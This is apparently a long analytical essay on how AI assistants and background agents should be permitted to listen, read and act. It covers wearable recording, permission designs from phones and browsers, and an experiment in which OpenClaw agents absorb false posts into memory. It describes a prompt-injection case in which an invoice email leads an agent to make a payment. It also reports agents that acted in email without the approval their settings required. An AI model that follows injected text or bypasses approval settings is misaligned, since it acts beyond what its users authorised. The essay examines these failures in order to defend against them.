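Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing an Apple Watch Series 12 over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap set to listen all day. Cox chatted with a barista who didn't know that the watch was transcribing. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included how the barista had got a video game at a discount. Cox then sat in a corner typing while the watch summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox hadn't been listening and hadn't consciously heard some of these details.

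That same weekend, Bot Mutiny reports, the watch also picked up a therapy session Cox's partner was having and part of a call the partner was on in another room. The partner read the summary of the therapy session and said it was inaccurate.

The CNN reporter used the feature for weeks, and IT Brief's *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026) republishes the results. Some summaries were useful: one preserved a detail the reporter wanted for a story, another was a reminder to text a friend about a musician, and a third gave a colleague the gist of a missed meeting. Many others were too vague to be useful, such as a recap of Thanksgiving plans that included the line "Reassurance given that there will be enough food".

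Other recaps were wrong. One misstated an important health detail from a private conversation between the reporter and their husband. Another placed the reporter at music trivia instead of a karaoke party. When a friend told a story about an acquaintance helping to produce a musical, the recap named the reporter as the producer. Dialogue from television shows and video games appeared in the same form as real conversations.

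Tangermann (2026) reports in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* that Victoria Song of The Verge had a similar experience when her watch summarized TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. The videos were presumably playing aloud, because Siri Recap pauses when the wearer listens through paired headphones.

These reviews show that such failures happen, but not how often. The CNN reporter describes three recaps with a wrong fact about real events, but the review doesn't say how many recaps the watch wrote in total. The error rate would be 10% if it wrote 30 over those weeks and 1% if it wrote 300. Reporters also have good reason to describe the strangest recaps and skip the dull, correct ones, which would make errors seem more common than they are. But they can also miss errors, because they can catch mistakes only in conversations they remember. Cox couldn't check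 what the watch wrote about the customers he wasn't listening to.

A proper count would need many wearers, all their recaps and a separate record of what people said. The reviews are much smaller. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) draws on two weeks of testing and AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) on a single day, both with beta software that Apple is still changing. But both reach much the same conclusion as CNN, that the privacy protections are real but the feature isn't very useful.

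### Whose conversation it is

Apple says that Siri Recap favors conversations in which the wearer takes part over those of passersby. It uses signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are. Neither signal identifies the speaker. A barista who talks clearly to one customer after another would score high on both, even if the wearer hasn't spoken.

When Cox asked about this, Apple repeated that the feature summarizes the conversations most audible to the wearer, giving the example of a lecture in a quiet room. A student at a lecture is silent too, but wants the notes. Software that relies mainly on audibility will have trouble distinguishing the lecture from the café.

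Song attributes the problem to a privacy decision. Siri Recap doesn't train on the wearer's voice, which makes it harder to detect when the wearer is in a conversation. With a voice profile, the software could check whether the wearer had spoken in the past few minutes and drop anything they took no part in. That would remove the other customers from Cox's summaries and most of the videos from Song's. It would also remove the lecture, unless the wearer specifically asked for it.

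The trade-off looks worse because it favors the wearer over strangers. A voice profile is sensitive information about the wearer, so doing without one protects the wearer but lets strangers' conversations into the summaries. Apple might be able to reduce this problem by keeping a profile inside the Secure Exclave, where the raw sound already goes. Even then, the barista's chat with Cox would have stayed in the summary, since Cox was part of it.

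The missing speaker labels involve a similar trade-off. This time they protect bystanders, because it is harder to attribute a remark to a particular person. But software that doesn't track who said what can easily attribute one person's story to another, which may explain the mistaken claim that the CNN reporter was producing a musical.

### Apple's case and the critics' case

Apple says the features let people stay present in a conversation instead of taking notes. In its answer to Cox, it also mentioned people who are hard of hearing, who could use Live Rewind instead of repeatedly asking a colleague to say something again. Apple compares a recap to notes someone might jot down after a conversation, which nobody needs permission to write.

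Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) points out that other companies sell gadgets that record entire conversations. Apple can also reasonably argue that if people are going to wear such devices anyway, one that deletes the audio and returns a vague summary does less damage when someone steals or demands the data. A CNN reporter found Siri Recap much less intrusive than two rival wearables, Amazon's Bee bracelet and Plaud's NotePin S.

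Apple's case for deleting the audio doesn't mention that nobody can then replay the therapy session to check the summary for errors. An Alexa owner who finds a false wake can at least listen to the recording. Apple tells wearers to confirm important information with the people involved, but people can't correct a summary they don't know exists.

Most of the critics accept that Apple's security is good but object to how the device affects people other than its wearer. Whittaker (2026), in *Watch what you say*, quotes Em, a privacy activist, who says the design does little for the privacy and consent of the people around the wearer. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to treating privacy as each customer's own responsibility, because it also depends on what people can expect of one another. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program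 at Santa Clara University, expects people to behave differently if anyone they meet might be "wearing a wire".

The two sides mostly address different threats. Encryption keeps the barista's remarks from Apple and from thieves, but not from the customer wearing the watch, who can read, save and share the summary and may well be the person the barista would least like to have it. Slashdot's *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026) quotes Cox making this point and calling Apple's approach a cryptographic answer to a social problem. Whether the wearer also legally needs the barista's consent depends partly on the state.

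The comparison with handwritten notes is also weaker than it sounds. People write down what they noticed and thought worth keeping, but Cox's watch took notes on conversations he had ignored, and it could have done so every day without any effort from him.

Whittaker's main worry is that Apple's size could make always-on listening seem normal, and that other companies may copy the feature with poorer protections. The reviews offer a reason to doubt this prediction, since a feature that people find useless may not spread far. But Apple's rivals could also conclude that the protections made the feature useless and leave them out. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thinks it may be impossible to build an assistant that knows more about its user while preserving privacy.

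Whittaker notes that Apple hasn't explained how people near a watch can opt out. For now, they have to suspect that Siri Recap is on and ask the wearer to switch it off. Wearers may also struggle to raise the subject. The CNN reporter usually asks for consent before recording, but found Recap harder to explain because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. Recap also stays on until someone turns it off, and the reporter sometimes forgot, so the watch summarized private conversations the reporter hadn't meant to share with it.

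## What an invocation should allow

Someone who asks a speaker to add milk to a list presumably means to allow much less than a wearer who leaves Siri Recap on all day. Security researchers dealt with a similar problem in phones and web browsers long before AI agents were common. Several of their designs treat a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, as the permission itself.

### Buttons that grant access

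In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions when people installed it, then granted them all permanently. iOS instead asked people the first time an app requested access to something. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) objected that Android gave apps more access than they needed. They also argued that iOS's prompts often interrupted people who already intended to grant access, which taught them to dismiss prompts without thinking.

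The researchers wanted an ordinary action inside an app to carry the permission. Taking a photo would work like this:

1. The operating system supplies the camera button, and the app only chooses where to put it.
2. The system activates the button after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't slide it under a finger at the last moment.
3. The user presses the button. The system knows the press is real because apps can't generate input for one another.
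4. The system takes the photo and gives the app that one picture.

The app never controls the camera, so it can't delay the photo until the camera points at something else. Recording a video keeps the camera open until the user stops. For a repeated task, such as a backup every 12 hours, the user sets a schedule with a similar button. The design also lets a spoken command, such as "Take a picture", grant the same permission as the button, although the team built only keyboard and mouse versions.

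The team examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 to see how much access they needed. Of these, 91 needed the camera, contacts and other protected resources only in direct response to something the user did. Schedules and other workarounds would have covered four more, leaving five that needed permanent access. The share that could work only in response to the user would probably be lower for agents, because much of their appeal is that they do things between the user's actions.

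Many people already assumed phones had such limits. Of 186 people shown an app that sends a text message after a missed call, 62% wrongly believed it could send messages only then.

In January 2026, Google's Chrome browser added a location button similar to the camera button. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes how websites can restyle the button but not disguise it, because the browser requires it to be opaque, legible and large enough. Pressing the button gives the person less control over access than in the 2012 design. According to matuzo.at's *Introduction to the new HTML element &lt;geolocation&gt;*, the first press still brings up a permission prompt, and one option allows access on every visit. If the person chooses that option, the site can then fetch their location as soon as the page loads.

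Google's evidence for the button comes from trials of an earlier version, in which the property site Immobiliare.it had 20% more successful location requests and Zoom had 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors. These figures show that sites got the data more often, but not whether they got only what people meant to share.

### Clicks that expire

Browsers are stricter about a few functions that websites used to abuse, such as opening pop-up windows. A page can use them only shortly after the user takes certain actions. MDN's *Transient activation*, a reference page for web developers, lists these as mouse presses, touches and most key presses. Moving the mouse or scrolling doesn't count, because people do both without necessarily intending anything.

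The permission expires quickly. It lasted about a second when Google rebuilt this part of Chrome, according to Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs*. Some functions also use it up. In Safari, for example, a page that opens a sharing menu after a click can't then open a window, because the menu has already used the click's permission, according to WebKit's *The User Activation API*.

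According to MDN, a browser also records whether the user has interacted with the page since it loaded. This weaker record lasts as long as the page stays open, but it unlocks only a few functions, such as some uses of audio.

Browser extensions can ask for a permission called "activeTab", which gives them access only to the page that is open when the user clicks the extension's icon or uses its keyboard shortcut. Without it, an extension that saves web pages for later reading would need permanent access to every website. According to Chrome for Developers, access continues if the user moves to another page on the same site, and ends when they go to a different site or close the tab. An attacker who takes over the extension therefore has to wait until the user invokes it, and can then reach only that site.

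On that site, however, the extension can run its own code if it has also declared the permission to do so. The click limits where and for how long the extension works much more than it limits what the extension does there.

### The confused deputy

A program can have permission for everything it does and still do something that nobody with the right to decide wanted. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

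Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file in its own folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the billing records with its notes.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license to write in the folder, and had no way to keep them apart. He called such a program a confused deputy. His solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify something and grant the right to use it. Users would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

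A household agent has the same problem as the compiler if it uses a single login for the shopping list, everyone's messages and the grocery account. If each request came with only a capability to add items to one list, the agent couldn't place an order by mistake while handling it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It concludes that capabilities are strongest when they are tied to one invocation, one object and a time limit, and when they leave a record. A capability for a whole email service, for example, still allows too much. The paper uses "invocation" to mean an agent's call to a tool, such as one that edits a list, whereas elsewhere in this discussion the word means a person's request. A system can combine the two by checking every tool call against the person's request.

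### Four limits

These designs suggest four limits that an invocation could set on an agent:

- When sensing starts. In the 2012 design, an app gets nothing from the camera before the press.
- Which sources are open. A click on an extension opens one site and leaves the others closed.
- How long access lasts. A browser's permission to open a window expires shortly after the click.
- Which actions may follow. A capability to add to a list doesn't allow a purchase.

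The third limit has to cover what the agent keeps, which the browser rules don't. Closing a tab ends an extension's access to the page but doesn't delete a copy it has already made. Assistants keep a lot of such copies. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. The users had all chosen to talk to ChatGPT, but it had created 96% of the memories without being asked to remember anything. The memories included health information about 35% of the users.

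For a household assistant, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Button press | Wake word | Overheard speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| When sensing starts | At the press | The device always checks for its name, but interprets only what follows | When someone starts a listening session |
| Which sources are open | The microphone and whatever the request needs | The same | The conversation, but no messages or accounts |
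| How long access lasts | Until the task is done; the device then deletes the audio | The same, but the device deletes everything at once if no request follows | Until the session ends; the device deletes speech that leads to no suggestion |
| Which actions may follow | The requested one, after reading back any purchase | The requested one if it is easy to undo; a purchase also needs a code or a press | A suggestion on a screen |

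The permissions shrink from left to right because the evidence that someone wants something gets weaker. By the earlier estimates, between 1% and 21% of a smart speaker's activations might be mistakes. A press is usually better evidence, though the Home Mini's faulty panel shows that it isn't perfect. Overheard speech comes with no request, so even the session that allows it should permit only suggestions.

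The limit on sources is the hardest to set, because people rarely say which sources they mean. The usual security principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can choose between plans that need different access. Asked to "get the usual milk", it could look at the last grocery order or search a year of family messages. The right action can also depend on details that pressing a button doesn't convey. Bagdasaryan (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gives the example of deleting an email, which may be sensible or harmful depending on its contents and why someone wants it gone.

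Software therefore has to interpret a request to determine what the request permits. Some commercial agents already do this, though not openly. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one test, they set Anthropic's Claude to require approval for an email tool, and it created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That is a reasonable inference for a draft, which nobody else receives. But Claude didn't notify them, and they found no way to turn this behavior off without blocking the tool.

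### Acting on an uncertain request

An assistant is never completely certain that a person wants something, so it needs a rule for when to act anyway. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed one based on expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Horvitz's program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted one, or do nothing.

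Let p be the probability that the person has the goal in question. The expected utilities are

acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

not acting = p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

The program should act if the first number is larger. Setting the two equal gives a threshold for p. If b is the benefit of acting when the person wants it, and h is the harm of acting when they don't, both compared with doing nothing, the threshold is

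p* = h / (h + b)

Suppose a smart speaker detects a possible request and estimates an 80% chance that it is real. The request might be to add milk to the shopping list or to order this week's groceries. A correct list entry saves the household one minute, and an unwanted one takes half a minute to delete. A correct order saves three minutes, but canceling an unwanted one and getting the money back takes 20 minutes. If the speaker asks for confirmation first, answering takes half a minute, including the interruption.

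| | Add milk to the list | Order groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting instead of doing nothing | 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 33% | 20 / (20 + 3) = 87% |
| Average result of acting | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 minutes saved | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = 1.6 minutes lost |
| Average result of asking first | 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3 minutes saved | 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9 minutes saved |

The same 80% probability is high enough to justify adding the milk but not placing the order. Asking is the best option for the order at any probability between about 17% and 97.5%, but for the list it is never better than adding the milk, because a question takes as much time as deleting a wrong entry.

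The minutes are invented, but the conclusion holds as long as an unwanted order is much more trouble than an unwanted line on a list. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and that a missed opportunity is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut also did less when its inferences were less certain. For example, it showed the whole week if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. A shopping agent could similarly put groceries in an online basket and leave the payment to a person.

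Horvitz's rule helps with only the last of the four limits. LookOut had to read each opened email to estimate p, and a smart speaker has to interpret speech before it can judge whether someone was addressing it. The rule can't justify that first step because it needs a probability, which the software has only after taking the step. The calculation also counts only the user's time, although other people may have something to lose.

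### Information about other people

Imagine that a guest called Anna mentions over breakfast that she is pregnant. After she leaves, her host says, "Alexa, add prenatal vitamins for Anna to the shopping list." The host intended the request, and the device carried it out. But the host shares the list with roommates, one of whom works with Anna, so the new item could reveal her pregnancy to a colleague.

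Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow in ways that fit its setting, explains what went wrong. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which applies the theory to agents with access to mail, calendars and notes, describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may move. Anna told a friend about her health, presumably expecting discretion, but a colleague learns about it from the vitamins on the list.

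*PrivacyFlow* identifies three typical ways in which agents break such expectations, and this request involves all three. The agent can pass on more detail than the task requires, as it does by including Anna's name. It can tell too many people, such as everyone who shares the list. And it can leave out the sensitive fact but give the recipient enough to work it out. Even without her name, "prenatal vitamins" might be enough for a roommate who knew that Anna had been to breakfast.

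The host's invocation doesn't settle any of this, because Anna bears the risk. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) notes that the people a user writes about also become subjects of the information. The same is true of people a user talks about. The Garner case reached a similar result on different grounds, since Lorlie Tesoriero's husband couldn't accept Amazon's terms for her just by setting up the device.

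Another problem arises when the assistant uses remembered information later. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that privacy depends partly on whether information moved legitimately from one context to another, even if the system was entitled to it at first. If the assistant remembers the vitamins and suggests baby presents months later, while Anna's manager is visiting, it has moved her news into a new context without a new request about her.

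People still don't need permission to mention their friends to an assistant. Hardly anyone would object if the host had asked for oat milk because Anna prefers it, and Anna might even have asked for the vitamins herself. A sensible agent could leave out her name, use a private list and forget the reason for the purchase. A little evidence suggests that people care about such precautions. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymization affected judgments of what was appropriate more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

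Contextual integrity is less helpful when people don't agree on what is normal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for agents, which can work across many settings on a single instruction. Some want to discard it because there are no settled norms for agents yet. The same problem arises with listening devices in kitchens, since people in the survey by Tabassum and colleagues were so divided. The theory clearly shows that Anna has a claim, but not always how strong it is.

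### Mistaken voices and tricked clicks

Someone might object that hearing a voice isn't enough to establish who is speaking or what they want. In the 2012 design, the operating system could at least rule out a press that an app had faked. With a microphone, it can confirm only that it received sound, which could have come from the owner, a visiting child or the television. Recognizing the owner's voice would help identify the speaker, but owners also say things they don't mean as requests.

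Buttons have a milder version of this problem. Roesner and colleagues describe a malicious game of tic-tac-toe that uses location buttons as its circles. The player presses them deliberately but does not want to share a location.

This is a good reason not to let a voice unlock everything an agent can do. It's a weaker objection to using a voice as one of several limits, because those limits exist partly to contain mistakes. If a voice on television adds milk to the shopping list, someone can delete it. For a purchase, the assistant can require a code or a press on the owner's phone, which a television can't supply.

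### Agents that read misleading text

An agent can receive a genuine request and then do something the user didn't ask for because of what it reads. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The payment goes through because the second agent's login is valid.

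A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that was only part of the material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

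Hardy was justifiably more optimistic about his compiler. It could already distinguish the statistics file from the file for the user's notes, and lacked only a way to pass this distinction to the operating system. A language model may not reliably make that distinction, so something outside the model has to enforce the limits. If the request for a summary granted only read access to the inbox, the payment would fail even if the message had fooled the model. David C similarly recommends that a model have no more privileges than an outsider while it reads that outsider's text.

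That works for summaries but not for every task. If the user says "pay the invoices that are due this week", the agent needs to read messages from outsiders and send money. A forged invoice could redirect a payment without breaking any of the four limits. Because the invocation alone isn't enough, the system could allow payments only to companies the household has paid before, or show the user the payee and amount before sending.

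### The burden of repeated requests

Having to ask for everything can be tiring, and for some disabled people it may be much worse. Pressing a button can be difficult for someone with a tremor, and a wake word may not work well for someone whose speech the device doesn't recognize reliably. A rule that requires a new invocation for each step could exclude the people who would benefit most from an agent.

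Under Horvitz's rule, asking before placing the order in the grocery example is worthwhile only if answering takes less than 2.4 minutes (0.8 × 3). If someone types with their eyes and needs three minutes to reply, both asking and ordering lose time on average, so the assistant should do nothing and the person gets no help. But the same person might need 30 minutes to order groceries unaided. Then asking saves 21 minutes on average (0.8 × 30 − 3), compared with 20 for ordering immediately (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20). Canceling a wrong order would probably take them longer too, which makes asking more attractive. Designers who use an average user's times would miss these differences.

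Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically, and that frequent requests to renew permission encourage them to choose "remember my approval". *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and acted in Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) argues that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of an agent, and found that people often granted too much or too little permission.

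An invocation doesn't have to add another permission prompt, though. The 2012 design avoided prompts by attaching the permission to something the user was already doing. It also let one press grant access to the camera and location together when an app needed both, but only in combinations the system had approved, so an app couldn't bundle in other permissions.

A listening session of the kind Malkin and colleagues suggest could similarly cover a whole task, with a single confirmation before the assistant pays. People who find repeated requests difficult could choose longer sessions or another way to signal, such as a switch or a glance. But in a longer session, the assistant hears more of other people's conversations. A user may reasonably choose that for themselves, but their visitors still need to know.

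### Help when nobody can ask

Some help is valuable because the person can't ask for it. Someone who has fallen and lost consciousness can't press a button or say the agent's name.

Horvitz's rule strongly favors acting here. Suppose calling a neighbor gains 1,000 points if the person needs help and loses 5 points if they don't. The assistant should then call whenever the probability that the person needs help is above 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. If it hears a thud and estimates a 2% chance of a serious fall, it should call.

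It could still ask "Are you all right?" first. If nine in ten people who are fine would answer, and nobody who is unconscious would, then silence raises the probability of a serious fall from 2% to about 17% (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1)). Asking delays help by a few seconds but prevents nine in ten of the needless calls. LookOut, by contrast, apologized and withdrew if a user didn't respond to its offer. That is appropriate for a calendar assistant but would be dangerous after a fall.

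But an assistant that listens only after an invocation would never hear the thud. Somebody has to give it permission to listen in advance, and the value of rescuing people doesn't justify making that permission broad. The software could listen only for a fall and a reply, process the sound on the device, keep nothing, and be able only to call one chosen person. Then only the first limit, on when sensing starts, has to be loosened, and the other three can be at least as tight as they are for a button press.

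*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly recommends authorizing background access separately from access that follows a user's action. Much less is at stake in the nightly search for milk than in a fall, so opening everyone's messages is harder to justify for the search.

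## Experiments on agents that run in the background

People already run agents much like the one that searches a household's messages for milk at two in the morning. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, whose agent reads his Gmail and summarizes the previous day's important messages. He is also building a module called Pantry Brain to track the groceries in his kitchen. Both run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and connect it to their messages, files and accounts.

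OpenClaw came out in November 2025. By May 2026 it had more than 330,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can read its code, so researchers can study its background runs more closely than those of commercial assistants.

### What happens when the timer goes off

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe how the heartbeat worked in the version of OpenClaw from January 24, 2026:

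1. A timer wakes the agent. The default interval is 30 minutes, according to Ge (2026), who examined the code in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*.
2. The software inserts a standard prompt into the conversation, and the language model processes it like any other message from the user. The prompt refers the agent to a file of standing instructions and asks for a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention.
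3. The agent follows the instructions. It may read email, group chats, news feeds or social networks, and it may use tools, for example to add an event to a calendar.
4. If the agent finds something the user should know, it sends a message. Otherwise it returns the acknowledgment, and the chat window shows nothing at all.

An agent that runs every half hour runs 48 times a day. If the household also makes 10 requests a day, 48 of the agent's 58 turns, or 83%, begin without a request, as intended. By the earlier estimate, a smart speaker with the same 10 requests and a high rate of misactivations would start by mistake in about 14% of its activations, an error rate its maker tries to reduce.

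The 48 runs are a maximum, because OpenClaw skips a run when the agent is busy or its checklist is empty, and owners can restrict runs to certain hours. Restricting them to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. would leave 26 runs, which would still make up 72% of the turns.

OpenClaw turns the timer on by default, so the owner may have decided only to install the program. This weakens the argument that the owner asked for all of these runs at once by setting the timer. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation as of October 2026, the first alert sent to an owner under the default settings explains the periodic checks. An owner whose agent never finds anything to report may never see that explanation.

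### Reading that nobody asked for

A session is the running record that a language model receives each time it takes a turn. It contains the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools the agent has used. By default, OpenClaw's background runs use the same session as the owner's conversations. This is useful because, if the owner has mentioned waiting for a parcel, the agent can tell them when it arrives. But it also means that whatever the agent reads during a background run enters the same record as the owner's messages.

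The session works as OpenClaw's short-term memory, and its long-term memory is a set of files in which the agent keeps notes for later sessions. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how a false statement might pass from background reading into the session, then into the notes, and eventually into an answer.

Suppose a neighborhood chat contains a false rumor that a dairy has recalled its milk. If someone asks the agent whether that milk is safe, the agent will probably search, find the rumor and say where it came from. The person can then open the chat, see that a neighbor heard it from a cousin, and ignore it. If the agent instead reads the rumor during a background run and makes a note, it may leave that milk out of an order a week later. By then the note may no longer include the source, and the owner doesn't know there is anything to check.

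Zhang and colleagues call this loss of the source "source laundering". They argue that it makes people more likely to trust a false claim, because the claim comes back looking like something their own agent knows. The attacker needs only an ordinary false statement, rather than the instructions used in prompt injection, so filters that look for suspicious commands are unlikely to stop it.

The argument is plausible, but the team didn't test the comparison with requested searches. A requested search at least lets people look at the source, though the source helps only if they do.

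### The experiment on a copied social network

Zhang and colleagues built MissClaw, a closed copy of Moltbook, to see how often background reading changes an agent's answers. Moltbook is a social network like Reddit, but its members are mostly AI agents. The copy let the researchers post false claims without misleading anyone's real agent.

They set up five OpenClaw agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agents differed only in a file that described their personality as bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. The researchers wrote nine false or misleading discussions, three in each of three domains:

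- In software security, the posts recommended a version of a real program that has a known security flaw.
- In finance, they recommended one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out its hidden weakness.
- In academic research, they praised a paper that doesn't exist.

An agent read one of these discussions during a background run. Later, a simulated user asked a related question, such as which version to install, which service to choose or which papers to cite. A language model judged whether the answer followed the false claim, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

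In the first study, the question came immediately afterwards, in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether the comments all agreed with it. Agreement among the comments made more difference than the author's status. This is worrying because one person with several accounts can fake agreement more easily than become a moderator.

When both signals were present, the bold agent followed the false claim 61% of the time. This is the paper's headline figure for short-term influence, but the bold agent was the most easily misled of the five. The average for all five was about 47%, and the skeptical agent's rate was 17%. Owners choose an agent's personality mostly for how pleasant it is to talk to, so they probably don't realize it can also affect how easily the agent is misled.

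Giving the agents access to web search hardly changed the average, which fell to 44%. In some runs the agent didn't search, and in others it searched but still believed the post. The bold agent's error rate on the finance questions rose from 67% to 92%, but this was an increase of only three runs, from 8 to 11 out of 12. The services were also fictional, so a search could not have found anything useful about them.

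### From the session into long-term memory

The second study tested whether a false claim would survive into a new session. After the background run, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and then the simulated user asked it to save what it had learned. The researchers tried requests of increasing strength, then started a new session and asked the agent the question. The third study repeated this with the false post among 19 harmless ones, which is closer to what an agent would see in a real feed.

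| What the user asked the agent to save | False post alone: saved | False post alone: later answer misled | One false post in 20: saved | One false post in 20: later answer misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Anything interesting from today" | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned that day | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
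| Any useful findings, after a review of the whole session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The table shows answers from agents without web search. When agents could search, the highest rate of misled answers fell from 76% to 42% for the single post, and from 18% to 11% for the mixed feed. Search helped more here than in the first study, but it was far from reliable.

The zeros in the first row are the most useful result in the table. These agents had read the same false posts but had no note in long-term memory, and none of them gave the false answer in a new session. The errors in the other rows therefore probably came from the saved notes rather than from a tendency of the model to choose badly on its own.

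A false claim reached long-term memory only after a user had asked the agent to save something. Someone who says "make sure everything important is saved" presumably means the conversation, but the session also contains whatever the agent read overnight, so the request covers material the user has never seen. Invocation offers little protection here because the user did ask for a save, and the agent did roughly what they said.

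The headline rates of 91% and 76% depend on the most sweeping of these requests and on a background run that went straight to the false post. The mixed-feed rates of 29% and 18% are probably closer to ordinary use, but they are less certain. They represent 13 and 8 runs out of 45, and the dip in the fourth row is only two runs.

Even one false post in 20 is a high rate for most inboxes. But the experiment tested a brief exposure, whereas a heartbeat runs repeatedly. An agent that reads 20 new posts in each of 48 daily runs reads 960 a day, so if only one in 1,000 contained a false claim relevant to its owner, it would encounter about one a day. The study doesn't establish whether repeated exposure at such a low rate would have the same effect.

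Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested one family of models on a copy of one social network, their false posts didn't adapt to the agent, and their save requests only approximate what real users say. A newer or larger model might be harder to mislead.

The experiment also lacks a comparison that matters more to anyone deciding how to build an agent. The paper attributes the problem to the shared session but doesn't include the same test with background reading in a separate session. The shared session clearly provides a route for the false claims, but it is unknown how much of the problem would disappear without it.

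### What OpenClaw has changed since

On February 16, 2026, after the experiments, an OpenClaw contributor proposed a fix that removes uneventful background runs from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues consider the fix only partial, because background reading can still enter the session the owner uses.

The October documentation describes a more cautious program with much the same design. The timer still goes off every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), the prompt still arrives as a message from the user, and the run still happens in the main session. But a new installation no longer looks for recurring work. An owner who wants regular inbox checks has to create a scheduled job for them, with its own timetable, off switch and history. Labels in the session's record now distinguish timed checks from other events.

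OpenClaw also changed where its alerts go by default. In April, it sent them nowhere, so an agent could keep working in the background without contacting anyone, according to its documentation at the time. It now sends them to the owner in a direct message, and skips the run if it can't find an owner. This sensibly prevents an agent from working unasked for someone it can't reach.

Background runs are also less separate from conversations than they look. When a run produces a meaningful result but doesn't notify the owner, OpenClaw can pass a short version of the result to the agent with the owner's next message. And during a run, the agent can replace its own checklist for later runs. An owner who approved a checklist in March may therefore have an agent working in October from one they never approved.

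### What current assistants may read and do

Most people who use a background agent will probably get it from a large company. In *Profoundly Proactive* (October 2026), Siegler, an investor who writes about technology, lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, GrokBot and Copilot among the new personal assistants, with Anthropic's Duet to follow. Siegler describes them as watching a person's inbox, calendar and to-do list and deciding what to mention.

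Siegler thinks people will keep using background agents mainly because the agents take the initiative. Someone who can ask for anything often can't think of what to ask for, and gives up after trying one task. An assistant that points out an unanswered email with a deadline has an advantage over one that waits to be invoked, because its owner doesn't have to think of asking.

Google's Gemini Spark and Meta's Muse can both work while their users are away. The table is based on Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* and *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, and on Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

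| | Gemini Spark | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| What starts work in the background | A time, an email that matches a filter, or news about a chosen topic | A goal or task the user has shared; Muse also makes suggestions unprompted |
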